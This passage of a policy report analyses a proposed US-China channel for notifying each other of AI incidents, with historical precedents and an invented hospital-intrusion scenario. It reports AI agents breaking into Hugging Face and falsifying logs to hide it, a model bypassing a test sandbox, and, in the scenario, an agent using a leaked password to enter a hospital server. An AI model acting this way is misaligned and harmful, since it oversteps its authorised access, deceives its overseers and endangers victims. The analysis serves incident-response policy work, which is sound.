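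Beijing would need evidence that is more common after accidents than after attacks. In another invented example, Beijing starts out thinking the two equally likely, then receives evidence that it would expect after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks. It should now put the chance of an accident at 80%. If a good intelligence service could fake the same evidence in half of its attacks, the chance would rise only from 50% to about 62%.

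Neither government is likely to start by assuming that a cyber operation the other calls unintended was an accident, because each has the other's deliberate operations in mind. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

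Some kinds of evidence are more persuasive than others, and the persuasive ones tend to give more away.

| Evidence | Why it points to an accident | How an attacker could imitate it | What the sender reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning before the victim complains | A spy has little reason to interrupt an operation that is working | Send the warning after taking what it wanted | How quickly its companies detect such behavior |
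| The data the agent looked for | It fits an ordinary task or test, and has little intelligence value | Collect harmless data alongside the real target | The task, which the victim could not otherwise know |
| Instructions and action logs | They contain no order to enter the network | Forge or edit them | How the company tests its models |
| The agent's written reasoning | It shows how the agent came to break in | Forge it, which is harder for a long record | How a possibly unreleased model reasons |
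| A repeat of the incident under test | The model does the same thing without an order | Train the model to do it | Access to the model |

An honest company could unknowingly share false logs, because its AI agents may have falsified them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity this way, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Investigators can check for this by comparing the company's logs with the victim's, which the agents may not have been able to change. But a match would show only that the company's agent carried out the intrusion, not whether the company intended it, since a company that attacked deliberately could also supply matching logs.

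Records made before the incident are better evidence of intent because they show what the company had planned. A company could also give an outsider a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone altered them. This would expose later editing without revealing the logs' contents, though the original entries could still be false.

The agents' reasoning allowed outside investigators to work out the motive in July, but it is also very sensitive. A rival can use a model's reasoning to train its own model, and US agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting such reasoning on a large scale. To convince Beijing that an intrusion was an accident, an American company might have to hand over some of the same kind of material. It would perhaps share a few thousand transcripts, compared with the millions of exchanges that the agencies say were extracted.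 The transcripts would have little value as training data, but if they came from an unreleased model, they could still show a competitor what that model can do.

The receiver can also introduce errors of its own. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, the mistake about the Chinese ship came from an American intelligence report that a source told CNN was "entirely false". Analysts who use similar AI tools to sift through a foreign accident file could misread it even if it is truthful.

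No file can completely prove that nobody gave an order, so a government's record of honest reporting probably counts for more in the long run. But governments have the least reason to send the reports that would most improve that record. If Beijing tells Washington only about intrusions that Washington would have found anyway, Washington learns little about Beijing's honesty. A voluntary report of a failure inside a Chinese laboratory would be much more convincing, but Beijing would also seem to have the least to lose by keeping such a failure secret.

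### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

The two governments were already arguing over what Chinese AI companies had taken from American ones. On September 8, 2026, sixteen days before Trump received Xi at the White House, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these companies used it to extract restricted capabilities, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

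According to the advisory, the companies have collected billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024. They sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from and got around American companies' regional restrictions. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that reportedly bypassed a British test sandbox in August.

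China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed on.

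In Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused Washington of treating commercial competition as a security matter to justify more sanctions. The article also went too far in saying that the advisory provided no evidence, because the advisory lists the models each company allegedly copied and the methods it used. But the list is hard for outsiders to check, and its dates are inconsistent. It places DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025 but includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. This may only be loose drafting, but a Chinese official who already doubts American claims will remember it when the same agencies attribute an intrusion to a Chinese laboratory.

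The dispute makes it riskier for each side to report incidents to the other. The NSA also receives American companies' voluntary incident reports. If the same staff read reports from China, a Chinese laboratory would have to consider whether details of an accident might appear in the next accusation. American companies will hesitate to describe a model's failure to a government that they believe knew about the copying.

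The advisory could also cause a more direct problem, because the agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make copying less rewarding. If a Chinese model trained on such answers later caused an accident, its developer might suspect American sabotage. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the published advice would give an investigator in Beijing a reason to ask about sabotage.

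### The November chip rule and the American lead

On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Chinese developers had been renting computing power abroad because the United States limits the sale of such chips to China. Suppliers now need a license to sell these chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions.

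The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, adds that the department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times, in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, that American policy was "driven by both domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles".

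China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. Bloomberg suggested in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* that the dispute could affect the AI dialogue planned for the same month. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent, whose department had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump there.

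The chip rule also affects what a Chinese laboratory can safely put in an incident report. If its agent escaped from rented servers in Malaysia, an honest account would include the location and perhaps the number of chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the data center's supplier has to find out whether Chinese companies own or control the center's customers. The report could therefore alert the Commerce Department to an arrangement that now needs a license, and the laboratory could lose its servers. In the inequality, the rule has raised C for any accident on such servers. A warning could omit the servers, but investigators would soon ask for the servers' records.

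The rule did remove one obstacle to sharing by formally rescinding the control on exports of model weights that the department had said in 2025 it would drop. But few American companies will want to send weights to China, so this does little to offset the damage to trust.

Trump has been open about his reluctance. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on September 26, the day after the two governments announced the channel, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Xi, by contrast, had said at the summit that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to Yadav's *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'*.

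Each position suits the country that holds it, since the country that is behind has more to gain from openness. A short warning about a runaway agent does not share technology in the sense Trump meant, and his own administration proposed the channel. But an American official deciding whether to send Beijing a file may overlook that distinction and withhold the file because of the president's remark.

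On September 8, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" in the AI race, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Twelve days later, he announced that the United States had proposed a notification system.

### What the experts expect

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be near the limit of what the relationship allows. His reason, which he gave at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, was that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, was also skeptical. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, he called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest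 of the year but said it "will not alter the fundamental choices the US has made" to compete with China.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua center that Fu Ying heads, said in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a notification system "doesn’t require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust" because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. McGuire would probably accept part of that, since he thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build confidence between them. He and Zhu had doubts about anything more ambitious, but neither argued that rivals cannot exchange warnings.

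George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, said in the same article that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built." He wanted to leave AI weapons and distillation for later, and both are much harder topics than a notice that an agent has escaped. He added that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, though he expected room for cooperation where the two countries have common interests. Sun is still right that a first notice needs little trust, but Chen's point applies at the next stage, when the receiver asks for logs.

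Each side might also fear that the other will leak its reports. Triolo argues that the channel can survive only if both sides protect sensitive information. That is a demanding condition, because a single breach could make both sides more reluctant to share every later report. If details of a Chinese accident appeared in an American sanctions notice, Beijing would have good reason not to send another report. But a government could also protect the information so tightly that the engineers who could stop the agent never see it.

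Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the two sides could readily set up the system but doubted that they would use it effectively. The unanswered calls after the Belgrade embassy bombing support his doubt. Sun proposes named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures to help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when the danger of miscalculation is greatest. These would help a willing official, but they would not make Beijing answer a call it had decided to ignore.

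Harjani also pointed out that the plan leaves out private companies. He said they will keep pressing for an advantage and the competition itself will change little. Triolo's proposal for domestic reporting rules would partly address this, since a company would have to report incidents to its own government even if it opposed telling the other one.

The experts also differ on which incidents governments should report, and this affects how much the channel would add. An incident that meets Kyle Chan's threshold of serious physical or economic harm is almost impossible to hide, so a government would usually have good reason to report it even without an agreement. Triolo's broader trigger, unauthorized access to computers in the other country, would cover quieter intrusions. Governments would be more tempted to stay silent about these, so a formal commitment could change what they do. But the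 broader trigger would also produce many more reports, and in each one a government would have to admit that an intrusion had occurred.

In Sisson's second category, deliberate attacks, a government could sometimes send a warning without accepting blame, for example if criminals in its country used a commercial AI model to attack the other country. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state actors were the most practical places to start cooperating. He doubted that cooperation would spread much further, because AI safety is so closely tied to competition over chips and models.

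Zhao cited a September proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced AI while keeping the American lead, partly by blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expected Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. American officials can therefore make the incident channel easier for Beijing to accept by keeping it separate from demands about chips.

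Some Chinese scholars are more hopeful about the longer term. Fudan University (2026) judged after the May summit that the prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising", but this was before the July intrusion, the distillation advisory and the chip rule.

### Whether technical bodies earn more trust than ministries

There is little direct evidence on whether either government would believe the other's scientists more readily than its diplomats. In the distillation dispute, China's commerce ministry objected specifically that security agencies had issued the accusation, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry said this used state power to interfere in normal commerce. That suggests Beijing might prefer to hear about an accident from a civilian body, such as the US center.

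But the center has close ties to the other side of the argument. Its parent department issued the chip rule. The center evaluates Chinese models as those of an adversary, although that experience would also help it check a Chinese account of an accident. It also worked on the October incident practices with NSA and CISA, two of the three agencies behind the accusation. The advisory refers readers to guidance from NIST, the center's parent agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

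CnAISDA's members depend on state support, and two of them belong to a ministry. An American official would have to ask whether any of them could publish a finding that embarrassed that ministry or contradicted China's intelligence services. The agencies that issued the advisory believe Beijing probably knew about the copying, so their staff may doubt state-backed experts who say Beijing did not know about an intrusion.

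Scientists in either country also cannot answer the whole question, because they would not normally know what their own intelligence agencies had ordered. A minister has more to lose if an assurance on that point proves false, because the other government would doubt the next one. After a serious intrusion, the government receiving the report would probably want both a technical account it can check and a political assurance from an official accountable for it.

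The private investigators' report on the July intrusion is the best indication of how a technical body becomes credible. It was more persuasive than a statement from OpenAI because it included findings that embarrassed the company that had invited them in. Neither the US center nor CnAISDA has published a comparable account of an accident in its own country.

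## Tasks the two bodies could take on

The US center and CnAISDA could take on four jobs for the incident channel: running its contact points, assessing incidents for the officials who run the contact points, maintaining the shared definitions and forms, and exchanging lessons after incidents. The US center is well placed to assess incidents and help write the definitions, if it gets the staff. CnAISDA can contribute to the definitions and the lessons, and some of its members could assess incidents for a Chinese ministry. Neither body is a good choice for contact point, because neither can speak for its government.

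### Published designs

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most detailed published design for such a channel. It gives the US center a supporting role and CnAISDA none. Elmgren and Koh wrote it after the May summit in Beijing, before the governments had agreed on a channel. They propose a voluntary line between civilian agencies that carries only technical facts. On the American side, the State Department would lead and the US center would supply the expertise, perhaps in an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from the department and a deputy from the US center. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the CAC, or the CAC could lead so that messages reach technical staff sooner.

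Elmgren and Koh consider the existing lines too slow and short of expertise. Calls on the telephone link between the defense ministries, for example, require 48 hours' notice. They also want the two offices to exchange routine messages to keep the line working.

They define an incident narrowly, as an AI system endangering life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response". The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have qualified, and the Medicare breach certainly would not have. They would also keep attribution out of the channel, presumably so that neither side uses the channel to accuse the other. That rule would need an exception for a government reporting an agent from one of its own companies, because the victim needs above all to know whose agent it is.

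In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue around the channel. The two governments would use it to agree on definitions, share routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, with subgroups that include technical officials and industry. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Those talks have lasted more than 25 years, but China suspended them in August 2022 and they resumed only in April 2024. Several generations of AI models would be released during a similar gap in an AI dialogue.

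An older proposal is modeled on the 1971 nuclear agreement, in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other immediately about certain accidents with nuclear weapons. In the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl (2024) suggested an equivalent for AI that could also require notice of major training runs and new military systems. Washington is very unlikely to accept that additional requirement now, because President Trump is reluctant to share anything that might make the United States lose its lead.

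Other proposals are more modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends lasting ties between technical experts in key government agencies. The US center fits that description, but most of CnAISDA's members are not government agencies. *Incident reporting*, a short proposal for the two countries, would have them report incidents within 48 hours through existing secure contact points. Reports would be confidential and would not lead to punishment. OpenAI's notice to Australia came 81 days later than a 48-hour deadline would have allowed.

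### How other notification systems have worked

After the explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union kept silent for almost three days, and a Swedish power station that detected the radiation raised the alarm abroad. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and the United States and China are now both parties. If a radioactive release could affect safety in another country, the country responsible for the facility must notify the other "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Members name contact points, and the agency keeps its own open around the clock.

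No such rule exists for AI incidents. China's reporting measures and the pending CISA rule place the main duty to report on the operator of the damaged network, while the convention places it on the country where the damage originated. A similar convention for AI would require the US government to report damage that an American company's AI agent caused in China, even if the Chinese victim had not noticed it.

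Countries have not always obeyed the convention. Japan informed the agency on the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011, but South Korea complained some weeks later that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, and scientists later identified the Mayak nuclear complex as the likely source. Russia denied this, and no country reported an accident. The amounts were too small to harm anybody in Europe. The convention does not specify how large a release must be to matter to another country, so the country where it happened, which has the most reason to hide it, decides whether to report it.

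The International Health Regulations have a more exact test for when a country must report an outbreak. Governments revised the regulations in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. Each country has a National Focal Point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. When officials there assess an outbreak, they ask whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can also ask about an outbreak it heard of from another source, and the country then has 24 hours to at least acknowledge the request.

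The system worked well in April 2009. American laboratories confirmed a second case of a new influenza strain on April 17, and the United States notified the WHO the next day. It worked much less well at the end of 2019. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website, asked Beijing about them on January 1, 2020, and received an answer on January 3. South Africa reported the omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days other countries had banned flights from the region. The regulations are meant to discourage such penalties but could not prevent these. A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented servers after reporting an accident would likewise learn that reporting can be punished.

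Computer emergency response teams cooperate with far less formality. A team that traces an attack to a foreign server asks its counterpart there to shut the server down, and a color label on the message shows how widely the recipient may share it. China's national team, CNCERT, helped found the Asia-Pacific group of such teams in 2003. CNCERT's director told China Daily in June 2013 that the team had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of that year and had handled most of them promptly. That is CNCERT's own count, but it suggests that routine requests still got through while the two governments were publicly accusing each other of hacking.

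No treaty obliges a team to reply, and neither country publishes figures on how often the other replies. Trust has probably declined since 2013. In December 2024, CNCERT publicly blamed a suspected US intelligence agency for attacks on two Chinese technology organizations.

In 2013 Washington and Moscow combined several of these methods for cyber incidents. Their emergency response teams would exchange technical details, their nuclear risk reduction centers would carry formal messages, and a telephone line would connect senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin. The United States used the message link in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in its election, and Russia continued to deny any involvement. Like the hotlines between Washington and Beijing, the link could not ensure an honest answer. The design would still suit AI incidents because technical staff can start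 blocking internet addresses while officials decide what to say.

### The contact point

A contact point needs authority to send and acknowledge messages for its government, secure communications, and staff on duty at all hours. It does not need deep expertise in AI models. Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, including cover for leave and training, so keeping one technical officer and one Chinese speaker on duty would take ten. On the rough assumption that each costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the desk would take a sixth of the US center's reported $15 million budget.

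The center has neither the staff nor the mandate for this. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out the center's new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its model evaluations while the administration implemented a new executive order. This instability makes the center less attractive to a foreign government that wants a lasting contact point. Asia Society also considers the center "politically awkward" as a formal diplomatic counterpart, because the expertise that makes it useful ties it to American assessments of Chinese models.

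CnAISDA is even less suitable, because it has no known staff and cannot commit the Chinese state. Singer and colleagues suggest that Tsinghua's best-known experts could form part of a secretariat if somebody created one. A secretariat could answer letters, but it would still need a government official to send a notification.

On the American side, the State Department's risk reduction center is the strongest candidate. It has exchanged formal messages with Moscow since 1988 and has watch officers on duty around the clock. CISA also has a permanent operations center and knows how to warn victims, but it does not conduct diplomacy. The Super Intelligence Force is closest to the president, but it is a task force with 120 days to write recommendations and may not exist when the first message arrives.

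China's foreign ministry can speak for the state, while the CAC can order a company to answer and already takes incident reports through its national hotline. CNCERT has the most practice working with foreign counterparts. A workable arrangement would be to send the formal notification to the foreign ministry, with a copy to the CAC, and let CISA and CNCERT exchange the addresses to block. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, would have to agree to hand over the daily work. Bessent has good reason to agree, since Asia Society expects the AI talks to stretch his small staff.

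### A technical desk behind the channel

Officials at the contact point need someone to tell them what the agent did, whether it has stopped, and whether the company's account is plausible. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance described the problem to Channel 4 News: "Is it really something wrong with the AI model or some deliberate action?" To answer such questions, a technical desk needs people who can read an agent's logs, access to the model, and computers on which to repeat the incident safely. It also needs a legal right to see the evidence, or a company willing to share it.

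The US center has much of this, including skilled testers and agreements with five large developers. It lacks a formal task of assessing incidents, an on-call rota for nights and weekends, and the power to demand logs. The Commerce Secretary could assign the task by order. The rota would cost less than a permanently staffed desk, because two or three experts could take turns. Only Congress could give the center a reliable power to demand logs, but written agreements could require the companies to preserve evidence and answer within a set number of hours.

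Other American agencies would be better suited to some incidents. CISA knows more about damaged networks and could help work out how an agent got in. Asia Society points out that the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. If an agent produced dangerous nuclear information, those agencies should assess it and keep most of their findings out of the channel. The NSA has the skills for many cases, but Beijing would put little trust in an intelligence agency's opinion that an intrusion was innocent.

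CnAISDA cannot act as a technical desk, but CAICT or the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory could do the work if a ministry ordered it. The CAC would have to obtain the logs, and CNCERT could examine the network traffic. Lee and Hedlin propose a similar division for AI safety in general, in which the CAC decides what companies must report, technical bodies develop and check the evaluations, and the economic planning agency weighs the effects on investment. They also want Beijing to consider a review as broad as the one Washington has given to the Super Intelligence Force. That review could name in advance a single laboratory to lead after an incident, so that the CAC does not have to choose one in a hurry.

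### Shared definitions, a severity scale and a report form

This task suits the two bodies best. It needs people who understand models, a few lawyers and translators, and permission from both governments to produce a draft. It does not require anyone to share an unreleased model or work overnight. The governments would have to adopt the final text, but they could let the experts maintain it.

The US center helped write the October definition of a control incident, and NIST planned its May workshop on incident definitions, lifecycles and categories partly to inform the center's work. CnAISDA can draw on the US-China glossary from Fu Ying's center and on the evaluators at CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. Elmgren and Koh list other material that a shared form could use, including the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. If the two bodies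 failed to agree, CISA and CNCERT could adapt the forms they already use for cyber incidents. Those forms can record addresses and times but have little room to describe an agent's behavior.

The severity threshold will be harder than the definitions. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises drafters to set escalation points according to "who can observe what data and when". A threshold based on the final cost of an incident would fail this test, because nobody knows the cost in the first few hours. The health regulations avoid the problem by asking questions that officials can answer early. An AI version could ask:

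- Has the agent entered computer systems in the other country without permission?
- Could the victim reasonably take it for a deliberate attack?
- Has it disrupted a service on which people's safety depends, or could it soon do so?
- Is the agent, or a copy of it, still active?

A country that answered yes to two questions would have to notify the other country. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet this threshold if the victim were abroad. The Medicare breach would also meet it, on the first two questions, although Services Australia rated the impact as low. Twenty false visa applications submitted through a public form would probably not meet it, and neither would an agent that escaped its sandbox but never left the laboratory's network. The sandbox escape would still be worth recording so that its lessons could be shared.

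The form should also cover agents that an outsider has hijacked, which the October definition leaves out. It could include a field for the source of the agent's instructions, with four options: nobody, the operator, an outsider or not yet known. In most first messages, the accurate answer would be "not yet known". The form should make that answer easy to give, because a government that guesses wrong on the first day will find it hard to correct itself later.

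### Anonymized lessons

Sharing lessons from incidents requires companies' consent, an editor who can remove identifying details, and a reader who can use the result. Companies also need some protection from punishment, or they will send only what the public already knows. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats reporters' anonymity and what happens after a report as separate design choices. It compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies.

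American aviation shows why it matters which agency receives incident reports. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's license, has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement except in cases of accidents or crimes. Like NASA, the US center is not a regulator. But its parent department enforces the chip controls, so a Chinese laboratory would want a written promise that the center would not pass on its reports.

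Removing a company's name from a report will often not hide its identity. A report about 1,200 agents that shared a message board identifies OpenAI to anybody who followed the news. Only a few companies in each country build the most advanced models, so even a description of an unusual test could reveal which company was involved. The editor could wait until there were several similar incidents and describe what they had in common.

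The center has skilled editors for this work, and NIST's planned community of interest would give it American contributors. CnAISDA could invite contributions from the companies that signed its safety commitments, and Tsinghua could host the meetings. Neither body has a published mandate to exchange incident lessons with the other. The center's mandate could be harder to change, because the US government would have to let it cooperate with institutions in a country whose models it studies as those of an adversary.

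A third party could avoid part of this difficulty. Singapore's institute could collect lessons from both sides, as could Britain's, which already tests both countries' models. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists and engineers into Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues, unofficial talks in which officials take part privately or not at all. Industry groups are another option. The Frontier Model Forum, which American AI companies founded, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and based on relationships, from incident reporting, which responds to a specific event. According to Asia Society, the forum is already sharing the method behind nuclear safeguards that Anthropic developed with the American government.

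China bans sending undisclosed software flaws abroad, whether the recipient is in Singapore or Washington, so using an intermediary would not avoid the ban. The institutes would have to leave the flaw out of the lessons they share or wait until it was public. CISA and CNCERT could handle ordinary security lessons, but they are less likely than the institutes to know why an AI agent cheated.

### An invented case: an American agent in a Chinese hospital

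Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, saw no clear way for either government to convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not an attack. The following invented case shows how the channel might provide that assurance.

An American company testing an unreleased agent asks it to collect figures on waiting times at large hospitals. At 02:00 UTC on a Tuesday in winter (10:00 in China and 21:00 on Monday in Washington), the agent uses a leaked password to enter the appointment server of a hospital in Chengdu. Its requests slow the server so much that the emergency department switches to paper, but nobody is hurt.

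The table assumes that the State Department and China's foreign ministry run the contact points, with the US center and the CAC supporting them. The last column shows which steps the two countries could carry out today.

| Time after entry | Step | Who acts | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | The hospital notices the slow server, saves its logs and blocks the intruder | Hospital | Yes |
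| 4 hours | The hospital reports the intrusion | Hospital to the Chinese authorities | Yes, if it grades the incident as serious enough |
| 6 hours | An alarm goes off at the company, and staff stop the agent an hour later | Company | Sometimes; in recent cases discovery took weeks |
| 8 hours | The company tells the US government | Company to the US center | Yes, but only if the company chooses to |
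| 9 to 11 hours | Experts read the logs and check that no copy is running | US center | Partly; it has the skills but no assigned task or known night rota |
| 11 hours | Officials decide that the incident meets the severity threshold | State Department, advised by the center | No; there is no agreed threshold |
| 12 hours | The company consents and officials check for secrets | Company, State Department and intelligence agencies | Yes, but without an approved form it could take days |
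| 13 hours | Washington sends the first message | State Department to the foreign ministry, with a copy to the CAC | No; neither side has publicly named a contact point |
| 13.5 hours | Beijing confirms receipt | Foreign ministry duty officer | No; there is no agreed reply |
| 14 to 72 hours | The two sides compare evidence and answer questions | US center and CAICT, through the contact points | No; there is no agreed procedure |
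| About 6 weeks | They exchange closing reports | Both contact points | No; there is no agreed form |

A "no" in the table means the step has no agreed procedure, so officials would have to improvise. For example, the American embassy could still deliver a note to the foreign ministry, but it would first have to find somebody who knew what the note was about and could pass it to the hospital.

The most dangerous period is between the third hour and the eighth, when the hospital knows about the intrusion but the US government does not. The Chinese authorities can see that the addresses belong to an American cloud company. If the channel allowed questions, they could send the addresses and ask whether anybody recognized them. The State Department would acknowledge the message and say it was checking, and the US center would forward the addresses to the five developers with which it has agreements.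 The developer in this case would search its records and find the agent perhaps an hour before its own alarm went off. The center could do this better than any other agency, and would need little more than a list of people to call at night. Even if none of the five recognized the addresses, though, the agent might belong to a developer without an agreement.

At the eighth hour, the company can still decide whom to tell. Lee and Hedlin note that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six technology companies signed in September, commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators. The company might prefer to write directly to the hospital, and Beijing would then hear about an American intrusion from a hospital administrator.

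The decision to notify is fairly easy. Three of the four questions in the test are answered yes, even though the agent has stopped: it entered a foreign system, could look like an attacker, and disrupted emergency care. Staying silent would also be risky, since the hospital has already noticed. Clearance takes longer. The company agrees that Washington may describe the incident but not name the company or the model, and an intelligence officer confirms that the draft contains nothing classified.

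At 15:00 UTC, which is 23:00 in China, the State Department sends this message:

| Field | What the message gives | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | United States, duty desk, with a telephone number | Nothing |
| Event | An AI agent entered an appointment server at a hospital in Chengdu | Names of the company and the model |
| Time | Entered at 02:00 UTC and stopped at 09:00 UTC | Nothing |
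| Status | The company has stopped the agent and found no other copy | Details of the company's internal systems |
| Source of instructions | Not yet known; no instruction to enter the server found so far | The test instructions and the agent's reasoning |
| Known effects | The agent read file names and may have slowed the server | Nothing; the company has not finished checking for patient data |
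| Way in | A leaked password, which the hospital should change | Where the agent found the password |
| Addresses | A list of those the agent used | Other addresses the company owns |
| Severity | Meets the notification threshold | The internal debate over the rating |
| Request | Confirm receipt and preserve the server's logs | Nothing |
| Next message | Within 24 hours | Nothing |

The message leaves out the model card, a developer's standard description of a model, although *Incident reporting* would include it. The hospital can change a password without the card, and a card for an unreleased model would identify the company and reveal the product to Beijing.

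At 15:30 UTC, the duty officer in Beijing sends a standard reply that confirms receipt without accepting any explanation. The foreign ministry passes the message to the CAC, which finds the hospital through its provincial office. CNCERT checks whether the same addresses have appeared on other Chinese networks. It finds a second hospital that had not noticed anything, and Beijing asks Washington about it the next morning.

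Over the next two days, CAICT prepares a list of times and commands from the hospital's logs, without any patient data, and the US center finds that it matches the company's version. The center also gives the agent the same task on a sealed-off copy of a hospital website, and the agent again looks for a leaked password in six of ten attempts. That supports the company's account, but the center cannot rule out that somebody gave a secret order. A senior American official therefore tells his Chinese counterpart that no US agency directed the agent. Beijing will have to decide whether to believe him, though the matching logs give it some reason to.

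The closing reports follow about six weeks after the intrusion, which leaves time for the summary that Chinese operators must submit to their authorities. The American report states that the company had not told the agent to avoid private servers and that its monitor did not check for leaked passwords. The Chinese report lists the damage and confirms that both hospitals have recovered. Months later, the center and CnAISDA could turn the two reports into a lesson for other laboratories, with the names of the company, the hospitals and the city removed.

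### The same case with the countries reversed

If the laboratory testing the agent were in Shanghai and the hospital in Ohio, the accident would be no easier to detect. The laboratory might not have to report it, because China's incident measures do not clearly cover an accident at a hospital in Ohio. Once the CAC learned of the accident, however, it could demand the logs more easily than any American agency could in the first case. Lee and Hedlin report that the CAC has recently required developers to make their models traceable and protect them against loss of control. Traceability records could help the CAC find the right laboratory if Washington first asked for help.

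Beijing has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Elmgren and Koh point out that the 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes a State Council white paper on national security that calls for "tiered management, and rapid, effective response" to new technologies. These plans could help the CAC rate the incident quickly, but they do not show when the CAC would tell a foreign government.

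Clearance would probably take longer in China than in Washington, because the duty officer might need approval from several agencies and from party leaders before admitting that a Chinese AI agent had entered an American hospital. The foreign ministry, rather than the laboratory, would probably have to send any evidence.

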